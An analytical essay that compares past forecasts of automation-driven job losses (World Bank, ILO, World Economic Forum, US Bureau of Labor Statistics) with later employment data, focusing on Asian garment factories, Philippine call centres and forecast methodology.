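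VOA's *Automation Could Slash Jobs in Developing Countries* reported that Kim said it was unclear how quickly the jobs would disappear. He repeated the two-thirds estimate at a conference in California on 1 May, and Business Insider's *The head of the World Bank is pushing a terrifying prediction* (2017) treated it as a forecast. *The Rise of the Robot Reserve Army* (2018), a working paper from the Center for Global Development, was more careful, converting the share to 1.8 billion jobs but keeping the word "susceptible".

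The World Bank's president himself presented jobs exposed to automation as jobs that would be lost, in a prepared text that the Bank published on its website. With many exposure figures, journalists are the ones who do this.

Kim also made a better argument at Brookings. Countries had traditionally grown richer by moving people from farms into light manufacturing and then into heavier industry, and he feared that automation would close this route, especially in Africa. The two-thirds figure is irrelevant to this concern because it estimates how many existing jobs could be automated, many of them on farms, whereas Kim was worried about factory jobs that would never be created.

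### The *World Development Report 2019*

Eighteen months after Kim's press conference, the World Bank published a flagship report on work, the *World Development Report 2019*, with a very different message. Its overview states that "the threat to jobs from technology is exaggerated". Pinelopi Koujianou Goldberg, the Bank's chief economist, told a reporter that the fear that robots had eliminated jobs was "not supported by the evidence so far" (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Kim's tone had changed too. At the launch he spoke mainly about skills and said that nobody knew what jobs children then in primary school would compete for (World Bank, 2018). But he still wrote in the foreword that robots would "eliminate many low-skill jobs" in rich and developing countries.

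The main evidence in the overview was the share of workers in industry, which includes construction and mining as well as factories.

| Countries | Share in industry, 1991 | Share in industry, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income | about 10% | about 10% |
| Lower-middle-income | 16% | 19% |
| Upper-middle-income | about 23% | about 23% |
| Vietnam | 9% | 25% |
| Laos | 3% | 10% |

Industrial employment had declined in many rich countries, but the World Bank argued that growth in East Asia had more than made up for it. This is good evidence that machines had not already eliminated most of the world's factory jobs, but weaker evidence about the effects of robots, because it doesn't show what employment would have been without them. Vietnam gained factories largely because foreign firms moved production there, and it might have gained more jobs if those factories had used fewer machines. Most poor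 countries also had very few robots before 2017, so their employment figures could hardly show the effects of robots.

Critics disputed the World Bank's optimism at the time. Edwards (2018) reported in *Civil society slams flagship World Bank report on the future of work* that some campaigners were unconvinced that fears of automation were exaggerated.

The World Bank only partly explained its change of tone. The overview does not mention the two-thirds figure. In the first chapter of the full report, the staff pointed out that estimates of jobs at risk varied widely, from 2% to 41% in Bolivia, for example. They criticised such estimates for relying on experts' opinions and for poorly accounting for differences in how quickly technologies are adopted. These criticisms also apply to the 2016 figure, but the World Bank did not withdraw it or publish a corrected one.

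The World Bank could fairly reply that it had nothing to withdraw. Goldberg was talking about jobs already lost, while the 2016 report estimated how many jobs could technically be automated and predicted no large net losses soon. The two flagship reports are therefore compatible. Kim's statement did need correcting, but in 2019 the World Bank shifted its emphasis away from that statement without saying it had been wrong.

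### Employment since 2016

National statistics since then support the staff's short-term forecast.

| Country | Automatable share, 2016 (unadjusted) | People in work | Workers in industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 77% | 762 million in 2016, 734 million in 2024 | About 29% in both years |
| Thailand | 72% | About 38 million in 2016, about 40 million in 2024 | A little over a fifth in both years |
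| India | 69% | 46.8% of people aged 15 and over in 2017–18, 58.2% in 2023–24 | Manufacturing only: 12.1% in 2017–18, 11.4% in 2023–24 |

Ethiopia conducts few labour force surveys, but its working-age population has been growing by almost 3% a year, and the available estimates show employment growing with it, still mostly on farms. In Vietnam, industry's share of employment rose further, from about a quarter to about a third.

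China is the only country in the table where fewer people are working, and ageing accounts for most of the fall. It also installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, so it is the best place to look for workers displaced by automation. Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang followed Chinese households and found that people in areas more exposed to robots became less likely to have a job and earned less per hour. National employment can hold up fairly well while particular workers lose out, as happened in America when Chinese imports arrived.

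India's figures are less encouraging than they look, because much of the increase came from women who reported working on family farms or for themselves, and agriculture's share of employment rose. Kim's fear that countries would no longer be able to develop through manufacturing fits India better than Vietnam. But robots are rare in Indian factories, and economists had blamed the country's weak manufacturing on its land and labour laws, poor infrastructure and low levels of schooling long before automation became a concern.

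### Whether robots brought factories home

Reshoring means moving production back to rich countries. If a robot in Ohio can do a job as cheaply as a worker in Mexico, the firm no longer needs the Mexican plant. A poor country could therefore lose jobs to automation without installing any robots, and the 2016 scores do not cover this.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2020*, on international supply chains, concluded that robots in rich countries had so far increased trade with poorer ones. It drew on work by the Bank economists Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers, who compared industries across countries between 1995 and 2015. Where robot use grew by ten percentage points more, imports from less developed countries in the same industry grew by about six percentage points more, and exports to those countries by about twelve.

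Robots lower costs, so firms sell more and need more parts and materials. If a carmaker uses robots to weld bodies and then sells 20% more cars, it also needs 20% more wiring, much of which people in poorer countries still assemble by hand. The extra orders can outweigh any work those countries lose to robots.

This average does not show the losses in countries whose workers do the same tasks as the robots. In another World Bank study, of Mexican districts from 2004 to 2014, Artuc, Luc Christiaensen and Hernan Winkler estimated that one more robot per thousand American workers, about twice the actual increase over the period, reduced the growth of Mexican exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%. They found no overall effect on Mexican manufacturing employment, because losses in districts with many automatable jobs offset gains elsewhere. Marius Faber, however, used a similar comparison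 and found that American robots had reduced Mexican employment.

OECD economists reported in 2018 that robots seemed to slow the movement of production out of rich countries, but found no sign that robots were bringing factories back. This is reassuring for countries that already have factories, but for those that have yet to attract any, slower offshoring means fewer new jobs.

The most famous example of reshoring was Adidas's opening of highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States. People often cited the factories as evidence of a trend, but in 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both and use some of the technology at its suppliers in Asia. The closures are only weak evidence against such a trend, because they reflect one company's decision.

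### Measured effects in Asia

By 2025 the World Bank had enough data to estimate the actual effects of robots on jobs in some developing countries. In *Future Jobs*, Arias, Fukuzawa and colleagues (2025) examined robots, AI and digital platforms in East Asia and the Pacific. The main result, reported in the World Bank's *New Technologies Have Boosted Employment in East Asia and Pacific* (2025), was that these technologies had increased employment. Machines had displaced some workers, but firms that became more productive had expanded and hired others.

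The World Bank's regional economists estimated that between 2018 and 2022 robots in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam helped to create formal jobs for about 2 million skilled workers and displaced about 1.4 million low-skilled workers from formal jobs. Like the job losses attributed to Chinese imports, these national totals come from local comparisons and are uncertain.

The new jobs mostly went to people other than those who had lost theirs. The World Bank's summary of *Future Jobs* (2025) acknowledges that some less-skilled workers ended up in the informal sector, where people typically have no contract or social insurance. Someone who leaves a factory to sell food on the street still counts as employed. In countries without much unemployment insurance, few people can afford to stay out of work, so displaced workers are more likely to take worse jobs than to remain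 unemployed. The number of people in work, given in the table of national statistics above, is therefore a poor measure of harm in these countries.

The World Bank's public message also continued to vary. Four months after the Bank announced that technology had raised employment in East Asia and the Pacific, its chief economist for the region, Aaditya Mattoo, named "trade protection and job automation" as twin challenges in the Bank's *Bolder Reforms Key to Generating Jobs and Faster Growth* (2025). The two statements are consistent if the first describes the past and the second the future, but neither contains a forecast that anyone could check against outcomes.

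In South Asia, the World Bank has studied AI more than robots. In October 2025, its economists reported that online vacancies in the white-collar occupations AI could most easily replace had fallen by about a fifth relative to other occupations since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The data cover online vacancies, not total employment, and most South Asians never find work through an online advertisement. Still, the result fits a rarely repeated remark in the 2016 report that the internet, unlike the mechanisation of farms and factories, affected well-paid office jobs even more than manual ones.

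## The ILO's forecast for South-East Asian factories and call centres

In 2016, the year the World Bank published its two-thirds estimate, the ILO applied the same American scores to South-East Asia. Jae-Hee Chang and Phu Huynh estimated in *The Future of Jobs at Risk of Automation* (2016), a working paper from the ILO's Bureau for Employers' Activities, that 56% of workers in Cambodia, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam, about 137 million people, were at high risk of displacement "over the next decade or two".

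The ILO also gave figures for particular industries, which makes its work easier to check than the World Bank's. It put 88% of garment and footwear workers at high risk in Cambodia, 86% in Viet Nam and 64% in Indonesia. The share was 89% for call centres and other outsourced office work in the Philippines, according to the slides for *ASEAN in Transformation*, an ILO companion report on five industries in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

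### How American scores reached Asian factories

Chang and Huynh took Frey and Osborne's probability of automation for each American occupation and matched the occupations to the categories in Asian labour force surveys. They then counted the workers in every occupation with a probability above 70%.

American and international lists of occupations do not match one to one. If one international category covers two American occupations, with automation probabilities of 90% and 60%, a simple average gives the category 75%. Everyone in it then counts as high-risk, even in a country where nearly all of them work in the 60% occupation.

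The result for call centres depends heavily on this matching. Frey and Osborne gave American telemarketers a 99% probability of automation, but customer service representatives only 55%. A Filipino who answers questions about phone bills is therefore classed as high-risk only if a statistician matches her with the telemarketers rather than the service representatives.

The method also assumes that people with the same job title do the same tasks in Phnom Penh as in Ohio, and that employers in both places can get the same machines at a price worth paying. Because an occupation has the same score everywhere, the gap between Viet Nam's 86% and Indonesia's 64% can only come from the mix of occupations that the surveys recorded, not from differences in wages or factory machinery.

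### What the ILO expected, and by when

News reports disagreed about whom the 56% described. UN News' *As robotics advance in South-East Asia, investment needed to build skilled workforce* applied it to "all salaried employment", and Reuters' *Millions of SE Asian jobs may be lost to automation* (2016) equated 137 million workers with 56% of the salaried workforce. That is impossible, because no more than about 120 million people in the five countries worked for wages. 137 million is 56% of about 245 million, which is roughly how many people there had any kind of work. Those who didn't work for wages mostly farmed, traded or helped in a family business.

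The working paper's phrase "all employment" is therefore right. The confusion may have come from the industry figures, which cover only wage workers. Cher (2016), in *Millions of Asean jobs at risk from automation*, correctly gave the national shares as percentages of workers: 70% in Viet Nam, 57% in Cambodia and 56% in Indonesia. The ILO's slides give 49% for the Philippines and 44% for Thailand.

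The ILO was also inconsistent about timing. In the companion report it looked ahead to 2025, and in the slides it concluded that technology would "change" many jobs rather than "replace" them. UN News reported that mass displacement was "not imminent". Someone who read only the working paper's main figure would have expected much worse.

The ILO's clearest prediction was about trade. According to UN News, it warned that automation could slow the growth of clothing and footwear exports as Europe and the United States brought production home, with especially serious consequences for Cambodia and Viet Nam.

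### Garment jobs since 2016

Employment has grown in the industries that the ILO thought most vulnerable.

| Industry | Wage workers at high risk (ILO, 2016) | Workers in about 2016 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodian garments and footwear | 88% | 600,000–750,000 | About 1.1 million in 2026, including travel goods |
| Vietnamese textiles and garments | 86%, including footwear | About 2.5 million | About 3 million |
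| Philippine outsourcing | 89% | About 1.15 million | About 1.9 million in 2025 |

Cambodia had the most to lose, because textiles, clothing and footwear provided about 60% of its manufacturing jobs. Estimates for the mid-2010s vary depending on which factories statisticians counted. The latest figure, from the Cambodian labour ministry and reported in Xinhua's *Cambodia's garment, shoe, travel goods exports hit 14.4 bln USD in Jan.-Oct* (2026), includes people who make suitcases and handbags.

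Export figures allow a rough correction. Travel goods earned $1.48 billion of the sector's $11.76 billion in exports in the first eight months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Cambodia makes 11.76 bln USD from garment exports in first 8 months* (2026). If a similar share of the sector's workers make travel goods, about 960,000 work in garments and footwear. That is still over a quarter more than the highest estimate for the mid-2010s.

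New factories are still opening in Cambodia. Kiripost's *Cambodia Adds 700 Large-Scale Factories as Industrial Workforce Tops 1.26M* reports that 700 large factories opened across all industries in 2025. In June 2026 a labour ministry spokesman described "a massive demand for labour", according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Welcomes 650 New Enterprises, Pushing Total Workforce Past 2.2 Million* (2026). The ministry has an interest in presenting a positive picture, but the export figures support his statement.

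The Vietnamese figures are less precise because they come from industry estimates. They suggest that employment grew by about a fifth, while textile and garment exports grew by more than half, from about $28 billion in 2016 to about $44 billion in 2024. Higher prices and more output from spinning mills, which need few workers, explain some of the difference. But Vietnamese factories also bought machines that cut cloth, attach pockets and trim threads. These machines reduce the labour needed for each shirt but do not replace sewing-machine operators, and while orders are growing, factories can use less labour per shirt without cutting jobs.

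### The pandemic, tariffs and moving orders

Many garment workers did lose their jobs during the decade. Cambodia's exports of garments, shoes and travel goods fell by about a tenth in 2020, when shops in Europe and America closed. That year the European Union also withdrew part of Cambodia's duty-free access over human rights abuses. Exports fell again in 2023, after Western retailers had overstocked, and then rose by almost a quarter in 2024. Robots are a poor explanation for a slump that reversed so quickly, because a firm that had replaced its workers with robots would not need to rehire them when orders returned.

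The best-known mass layoffs in the neighbouring countries also had other causes. PouYuen, a Taiwanese-owned shoe factory in Ho Chi Minh City, dismissed about 8,000 people in 2023 and blamed a lack of orders. Sritex, one of Indonesia's largest textile companies, closed in 2025 and laid off more than 10,000 people. It had gone bankrupt under heavy debts while Indonesian mills were losing customers to cheap Chinese cloth.

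American tariffs are a newer threat. Prachatai (2026), a Thai news site, reported that Cambodian factories faced a 19% tariff, and that orders were holding steady but uncertainty had grown.

The growth, too, had causes unrelated to technology. Buyers moved orders out of China as Chinese wages rose and the United States put tariffs on Chinese goods. Thong Mengdavid, a Cambodian researcher, told Xinhua that trade agreements and new investment from China, South Korea and Japan had helped. Some of Cambodia's new jobs therefore moved there from China and do not show that sewing work has grown worldwide.

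The ILO warned that orders could leave South-East Asia for automated factories in Europe and America. Instead, brands that left China mostly moved to other countries where workers guide sewing machines by hand.

### Why sewing resisted robots

Machines pick, clean, spin and weave cotton with hardly any human help. Hackaday's *Filling the Automation Gap in Garment Manufacturing* (2016) describes how abruptly this automation ends once the cloth is woven, and calls clothes "still a mostly handmade product".

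Sewing is hard to automate mainly because cloth is limp. A robot that welds car doors can repeat the same movement thousands of times because every door has the same shape. A sleeve stretches when pulled, folds when pushed, and lies a little differently each time. A machinist feels this and corrects it with her fingers while the needle is running. A robot has to find the edge of the cloth with a camera, work out how it has shifted and move it without creasing it, many times a second. In 2016 the American inventor Jonathan Zornow stiffened the cloth with a plastic that dissolves in water, so that an ordinary industrial robot could handle it like a sheet of metal. This added one stage before sewing, to stiffen the cloth, and another afterwards, to wash the plastic out.

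Frey and Osborne had expected irregular objects to remain hard for machines to handle, and limp cloth is a good example. Yet their classifier gave sewing machine operators an 89% probability of automation. It relied on general ratings of dexterity, which do not record what a worker handles.

Low wages are another reason. In its slides, the ILO estimated that using sewing robots in the United States would save about $180,000 over five years, starting in 2016. It expected considerable savings in China from 2020, when robots would cost half as much. But the saving depends on the pay of the workers a robot replaces. Over five years of full-time work, an American on the federal minimum wage would earn about $75,000, while a Cambodian garment worker on the 2016 minimum of $140 a month would earn $8,400. The Cambodian minimum has since risen to $210 a month, which is still far too low to justify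 most robots.

Factories also sew most styles in short runs. Suppose it costs $10,000 to program and adjust an automated line for a new garment. That adds 10 cents to each shirt in a run of 100,000 plain white T-shirts, but $5 to each dress in a run of 2,000, which may be more than the whole cost of sewing one by hand. A skilled machinist can switch from one dress style to another in a few hours. *Robo-top*, a BBC article from May 2026, similarly says that customers like to choose from an endless range of shapes, colours and designs.

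### What became of the Sewbots

The "sewbots" in the ILO's slides are named after machines made by SoftWear Automation, an Atlanta company that grew out of research at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The machines track the cloth with cameras and move it under the needle.

SoftWear's most ambitious project was in Arkansas. According to Electronics360's *Robots Are Sewing up the Future* (2018), the company installed 21 T-shirt production lines in a factory there in the summer of 2017. The factory's Chinese owner, Tianyuan Garments, expected labour to cost about 33 cents per shirt, and its chairman said that even the cheapest labour market in the world could not compete.

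By 2019 the plans were smaller. Quinn (2019) reported in the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* that a new factory with up to 24 Sewbots would soon make more than a million T-shirts a year, with each machine finishing a shirt about every 30 seconds. At that speed, 24 machines would make a million shirts in about 350 hours, or nine working weeks. The company must therefore have expected the machines either to stand idle for most of the year or to average a slower speed.

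SoftWear Automation now offers T-shirts made to order near the customer, with delivery in days instead of months. This is a sensible use for the machines, because shops may pay extra for speed, but it is a much smaller business than replacing Asia's garment factories. Palaniswamy Rajan, the company's chief executive, told the BBC that a third generation of Sewbots would make T-shirts for the same cost as importing them to the United States, but he declined to give details of the technology. His claim implies that the company's earlier lines in Arkansas did not beat the cheapest labour in the world.

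In 2016 the ILO treated the sewing robot as a machine that already saved money in America and would soon do so in China. Ten years later, the robot's maker is still promising to match the price of an imported T-shirt, one of the simplest garments to make.

### Philippine call centres and AI

Call centres grew even faster than garment factories. The industry's trade body, the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines, counted about 1.15 million outsourcing workers in 2016 and about 1.9 million in 2025, most of them in call centres. In 2016 the association set a goal of 1.8 million jobs by 2022. The industry had only about 1.57 million by then and passed 1.8 million two years late, but the goal was still much more accurate than the 89% figure, if that is read as a forecast.

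Since 2016, the technology for automating call centres has changed far more than the technology for automating sewing. Automated phone systems could then read out a bank balance but could not follow a customer's rambling account of a billing mistake. Language models can, and a call centre's client can connect one to its own phone lines without building a factory.

The best evidence on how generative AI affects call-centre work is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, while their employer was introducing an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. If the number of problems stayed the same, 87 agents with the assistant could do the work of 100 without it. But the study measured productivity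 at one company, not employment, and its data predate today's much more capable models.

Call centres could make a cut of that size just by hiring less, because so many agents quit. If 300 of a centre's 1,000 agents leave in a year and AI lets it manage with 870, it hires 170 replacements instead of 300. Early displacement is therefore easier to detect in hiring than in layoffs.

So far the signs are mild. The industry's workforce grew by about 8% in 2023, 7% in 2024 and 4% in 2025. In a survey the trade association reported in 2025, 8% of companies said AI had reduced their workforce, while 13% said it had increased it. But companies that sell outsourcing have an interest in presenting AI as harmless, and a survey that counts companies gives a small firm that hired ten people as much weight as a large one that cut a thousand.

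The slowdown could also have causes other than AI. American clients, who buy most of the industry's services, had grown more cautious about spending, and members of Congress had proposed penalties for moving call centre work abroad. If AI were already doing a large share of the work, revenue should have grown much faster than the workforce, unless clients had taken the savings as lower prices. In 2025 revenue grew by about 5%, only slightly faster than the number of workers. AI may well have slowed hiring, but the figures to 2025 cannot show by how much, and they predate the models released in 2026.

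### Ten years into the forecast

The first decade of "the next decade or two" has now passed. If 137 million workers had faced at least a 70% chance of displacement by 2026, at least about 96 million should have lost their jobs to machines. Employment in the five countries has instead grown by roughly 40 million. Growth does not rule out displacement, but if machines had taken over nearly two in every five jobs, there would be clear signs of it in the industries at greatest risk, and those industries expanded.

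Chang and Huynh's score for sewing machine operators was wrong about the technology as well as about employers' behaviour. The operators kept their jobs partly because their wages were low, but for most clothes no machine could have replaced them at any reasonable price. Chang and Huynh therefore could not defend this score by saying, as Frey and Osborne did of their own work, that they were measuring what machines could do. Even for other jobs, that defence is weaker for them than for Frey and Osborne, because they wrote of "displacement" and gave a period for it.

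The companion report has proved more accurate. Its forecast that technology would change more jobs than it replaced by 2025 fits what happened in Vietnamese garment factories and, so far, in Philippine call centres. But this forecast was much vaguer, and almost any outcome short of mass layoffs would have fitted it.

Overestimating job losses can lead to harmful policies. At the launch in 2016, Deborah France-Massin, who directed the ILO bureau behind both reports, said that countries competing on low wages needed to "reposition themselves". Better schools and more engineers would have been useful whether or not sewing was automated. But if Cambodia had discouraged new garment factories because of the 88% estimate, it would have missed out on a few hundred thousand jobs, most of them for women with few better options.

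The ILO has since changed its method. In a 2026 study of ASEAN, it estimated that nearly 80 million workers were exposed to generative AI but found no widespread job losses yet, according to Changemakr Asia's *Nearly 80 Million ASEAN Workers Face Generative AI Exposure*. Christian Viegelahn, the study's lead author, said that outcomes would depend more on policy than on exposure alone. The 80 million figure does not update the earlier 137 million, because it covers a different technology and more countries, and the ILO no longer describes these workers as at high risk of displacement.

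The longer time frame in the 2016 forecast ends in 2036. Garment workers could be displaced on that scale by then only if someone built a robot that can sew many kinds of clothes and factories bought hundreds of thousands of them. Call centre workers are more vulnerable, because software that can handle their calls already exists and clients can adopt it within months.

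## Job forecasts that carry a date: employer surveys, official projections and short-term outlooks

The ILO gave its forecast for South-East Asian factories a window of ten to twenty years. Other forecasters name a single year, so their forecasts are easier to check. Their record helps show how well anyone can forecast employment, whether or not a new technology is involved.

### The *Future of Jobs* surveys

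The World Economic Forum, best known for its annual meeting in Davos, is a private foundation with no member governments, but people often quote its job figures beside those of the IMF and the ILO. Every two or three years since 2016, it has asked large employers how they expect their workforces to change and turned the answers into totals for many countries.

| Edition | Employers surveyed | Target year | Jobs displaced | Jobs created | Net change |
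|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Over 350 | 2020 | 7.1 million | 2.1 million | About −5 million |
| September 2018 | Over 300 | 2022 | 75 million | 133 million | +58 million |
| October 2020 | 291 | 2025 | 85 million | 97 million | +12 million |
| May 2023 | 803 | 2027 | 83 million | 69 million | −14 million |
| January 2025 | Over 1,000 | 2030 | 92 million | 170 million | +78 million |
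| December 2026 | Over 1,500 | 2032 | 128 million | 217 million | +89 million |

The Forum's net jobs forecast changed sign three times in six editions. In *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016), the Forum predicted a net loss across 15 economies. In *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018), it predicted a large net gain across 20, which it attributed to businesses understanding the opportunities in technology much better. But the number of jobs it expected to be displaced had also risen tenfold in under three years. Nothing in the world economy changed that much, so most of the increase must have come from how the Forum calculated its totals.

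In 2023 the Forum again expected a net loss of jobs, according to its press release in eTrade for all's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023). Less than two years later it expected a gain of 78 million jobs, according to State of AI, a website of research notes.

### From survey answers to world totals

*The Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018) shows most clearly how the Forum scales up its survey. The companies surveyed had just over 15 million employees, and expected to lose 984,000 jobs and add 1.74 million by 2022. The Forum applied these trends to all employees of large non-farm firms in the 20 economies, in effect multiplying the answers by about 76. If it scaled up the number of employees by the same factor, it assumed that these firms employed over 1.1 billion people, about a third of the world's workers, which seems far too many. The Forum called its totals "one set of estimates" and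 advised readers to treat them with caution.

In 2020 the scaled totals showed a net gain in jobs, although employers' answers implied a net loss. According to *The Future of Jobs Report 2020*, employers expected increasingly redundant roles to shrink from 15.4% of their workforce to 9%, and emerging roles to grow from 7.8% to 13.5%. That is a loss of 6.4 percentage points and a gain of 5.7, yet the Forum's totals had 12 million more jobs created than displaced. Giving some industries or countries more weight could explain the difference, but the report contains no formula.

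Saadia Zahidi, a managing director at the Forum, told reporters that year that job destruction had sped up and job creation had slowed, the NZ Herald reported. The survey answers support only her claim about job creation. Employers surveyed in 2018 expected declining roles to shrink by 10 percentage points as a share of their workforce, while those surveyed in 2020 expected a fall of 6.4 points.

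The World Economic Forum explained its method better in 2023. Its *Jobs outlook* chapter describes combining employers' expected growth rates for each role with ILO data on how many people hold it. For example, a bank might expect bookkeepers to fall from 10% of its staff to 6%, while a retailer expects them to rise from 5% to 6%. The two shares add up to 15 points at the start and 12 at the end, a fall of 20%. If the ILO data include 20 million bookkeepers, the Forum would count 4 million of their jobs as displaced. The data covered 673 million employees, about a fifth of the world's workers.

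This method treats a falling share as a falling number, but the number of workers in a role can rise even as its share falls. If the bank doubles its staff from 1,000 to 2,000 while bookkeepers fall from 10% to 6% of the total, it ends up with 120 bookkeepers instead of 100. Shares of a workforce must also add up to 100%, so when one role's share falls, the share of at least one other must rise. Answers to questions about shares can therefore show which roles employers expect to grow relative to others, but very little about total employment.

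The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* (2020) did not survey a random sample of employers. It explains that the questionnaire went mainly to the Forum's own partners and contacts, and that the results leave out firms with fewer than 100 employees and all informal work. The answers also sometimes conflicted, as when professional services companies listed business services and administration managers among both emerging and redundant roles.

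### Why nobody can check the 85 million

The deadline for the 2020 forecast passed at the end of 2025, but nobody can say whether machines displaced 85 million jobs. Statistical offices count how many people work in each occupation and how many lose their jobs, but they don't record which jobs ended because of "a shift in the division of labour between humans and machines", the Forum's definition of displacement. Estimating that would require working out what employment in 26 economies would have been without the shift.

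Ordinary turnover would also hide the effect. American employers alone lay off or dismiss about 20 million people in a normal year, or about 100 million over five years, for all sorts of reasons. Some workers whose jobs are displaced might not be dismissed at all, because companies in the survey hoped to move half of the workers displaced by technology into other jobs.

Even the date is uncertain, because the Forum asked companies about their plans up to 2024 but published a total for 2025. The Forum wrote in its report that 85 million jobs "may be displaced", but in its press release, which Scoop's *Recession and Automation Changes Our Future of Work* (2020) reproduced, it wrote that automation "will disrupt" them.

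Some of the Forum's narrower forecasts are easier to check. In 2016 it expected health care to have the greatest job losses of any industry by 2020. In the United States, health care and social assistance gained more than a million jobs between 2015 and 2020, despite the pandemic. In 2018 employers expected machines' share of working hours to rise from 29% to 42% by 2022. In the 2023 edition, employers put machines' share of tasks at 34% and expected it to reach about 42% by 2027, five years later than employers had forecast in 2018.

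The Forum did better on clerical work. In *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2016), it expected two-thirds of job losses to be in routine office jobs, and the number of secretaries and data-entry clerks in the United States has kept falling. But that number had already been falling for decades, so the decline was not difficult to forecast. In 2020 the Forum's list of declining roles also included accountants and auditors, but their number in the United States grew by more than a tenth over the next four years.

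### The December 2026 edition

In *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), the Forum expects 89 million more jobs to be created than displaced by 2032, an increase of 6%. The world's labour force grows by about 1% a year, so employment would rise by about 5% in five years if the share of people with jobs stayed the same. The expected increase is therefore weak evidence of how technology will affect the number of jobs.

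The Forum estimates that AI alone will bring a net gain of 0.4 million jobs. The figure is small because the expected gains and losses nearly cancel out, even though employers expect AI both to create and to displace more jobs than any other trend. If AI created 20.4 million jobs and displaced 20 million, for example, a 3% error in either number could turn the gain into a loss. The Forum's overall forecast has also reversed three times, so the sign of this estimate deserves little confidence.

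### How the US Bureau of Labor Statistics scores itself

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year projections for about 800 occupations. Its staff check their accuracy when the target year arrives. Rosenthal, then a senior official there, described this practice in the bureau's journal in 1997.

The bureau's economists begin with the labour force, which they estimate from population forecasts and trends in the share of each group that works. They then use a model of the whole economy to project total employment, assuming full employment in the target year. They divide this total among about 300 industries, and each industry's jobs among occupations. If they expect hospitals to employ 6 million people, 30% of them nurses, they project 1.8 million hospital nurses.

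The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Methods of Projections Evaluation* explains that staff also compare each projection with a naive model, a simple rule that anyone could have applied. For industries, the rule assumes that the trend of the previous ten years will continue. The OECD had no such benchmark when it checked its automation scores. *Industry Projections Evaluation* gives the bureau's results for 2014–24.

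| Jobs in 2024, in millions | Bureau's projection | Naive trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-farm employees | 149.1 | 137.9 | 158.6 |
| Manufacturing | 11.4 | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| Transportation and warehousing | 4.8 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| Retail trade | 16.1 | 14.6 | 15.5 |
| Health care and social assistance | 21.9 | 21.7 | 22.5 |

The bureau's projection of total employment was 6% too low, while the naive trend was 13% too low. The trend was fairly easy to beat because it was based on a decade that included the worst recession since the 1930s. The most striking case is manufacturing, where continuing the previous decade's losses from 2014 would have left 8.4 million factory jobs in 2024. The bureau projected a much smaller decline, but employment grew. Among the industries in the table, the bureau's largest miss was in transport and warehousing, probably because it underestimated how many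 warehouse and delivery jobs online shopping would create.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that it correctly projected whether occupations would grow or decline 86% of the time. But its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* shows that 18 of the 22 major occupational groups grew, so a forecaster who expected every group to grow would have been right about 82% of them.

A harder test is whether the bureau foresaw changes in the mix of jobs. Its staff added up the gaps between each occupation's projected and actual share of all jobs, and the total was 19.6 percentage points. The naive model for occupations assumes that every share stays the same, so its total of 21.1 points also measures how much the mix changed. The bureau's total was only about 7% lower. Its projections were closer than the naive model's for 475 occupations and further off for 345. Changes in the official list of occupations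 probably added to both totals.

The bureau did better with broad groups, where its error was about a sixth smaller than the naive model's. Its error was about two-thirds smaller for production workers and 30% smaller for office and administrative staff, two groups that machines and computers had long been affecting. The gradual effects of an established technology seem to be partly predictable.

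Earlier evaluations had similar results. Veneri (1997) found that the projections for 1995 had the right direction of change in all nine major groups but generally underestimated its size. In a later round that included the recession of 2007–09, the Bureau of Labor Statistics correctly identified which occupations would grow faster than the economy only 57% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, calculates that the bureau has underestimated the total change in the job mix by a factor of two to three.

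Heppner's most extreme example is data scientists, whose number grew by 553% when the projection was 23%. Some of that growth may come from relabelling existing jobs, because data scientists only got their own entry in the official list of occupations in 2018. Even so, a technology had created a large occupation that the bureau did not foresee. The Cleveland Fed's *Estimating Occupational Employment* (2026) warns that such projections are "not designed to predict" sudden changes like the arrival of a new technology.

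The bureau is unusual in publishing its forecast errors alongside a benchmark that is sometimes more accurate. It did not evaluate its projections for 2010–20, because the pandemic had distorted the 2020 data. That is understandable, but it leaves a year of exceptional job losses out of the record.

### Unemployment one or two years ahead

The IMF, the OECD and the ILO also forecast unemployment over much shorter periods. In calm years their forecasts are close to the outcome. In January 2024 the ILO forecast a world unemployment rate of 5.2% for that year, and a year later it estimated that the rate had been 5.0%.

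The largest errors come when economies enter or leave recession. Economists usually forecast unemployment from expected economic growth, on the rule of thumb that unemployment rises when growth is weak. Laurence Ball, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani confirmed in 2015 that professional forecasts of growth and unemployment follow this pattern. A forecaster who fails to foresee a recession will therefore also miss the job losses.

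Forecasters rarely foresee recessions. In 2019 Andrew Brigden of Fathom Consulting, a London research firm, counted 469 national downturns since 1988. The IMF had predicted four of them by the spring of the year before, and 111 by the spring of the year they happened. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office concluded in 2014 that the fund's forecasts were about as accurate as private economists', but tended to be too optimistic in recessions and crises. The OECD reviewed its own forecasts for 2007–12 and found that it had repeatedly overestimated growth.

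In 2013, IMF economists Olivier Blanchard and Daniel Leigh found that forecasters had underestimated how much unemployment would rise in European countries that were cutting their budget deficits. The forecasters had assumed that the cuts would reduce demand less than they did.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2010: Greek unemployment in 2012 | 15% | About 25% |
| ILO, January 2020: change in world unemployment in 2020 | +2.5 million | About +33 million |
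| IMF, April 2020: US unemployment in 2021 | 9.1% | About 5.4% |
| OECD, July 2020: unemployment in member countries at the end of 2020 | Nearly 10%, or 12% with a second wave of infections | About 7% |

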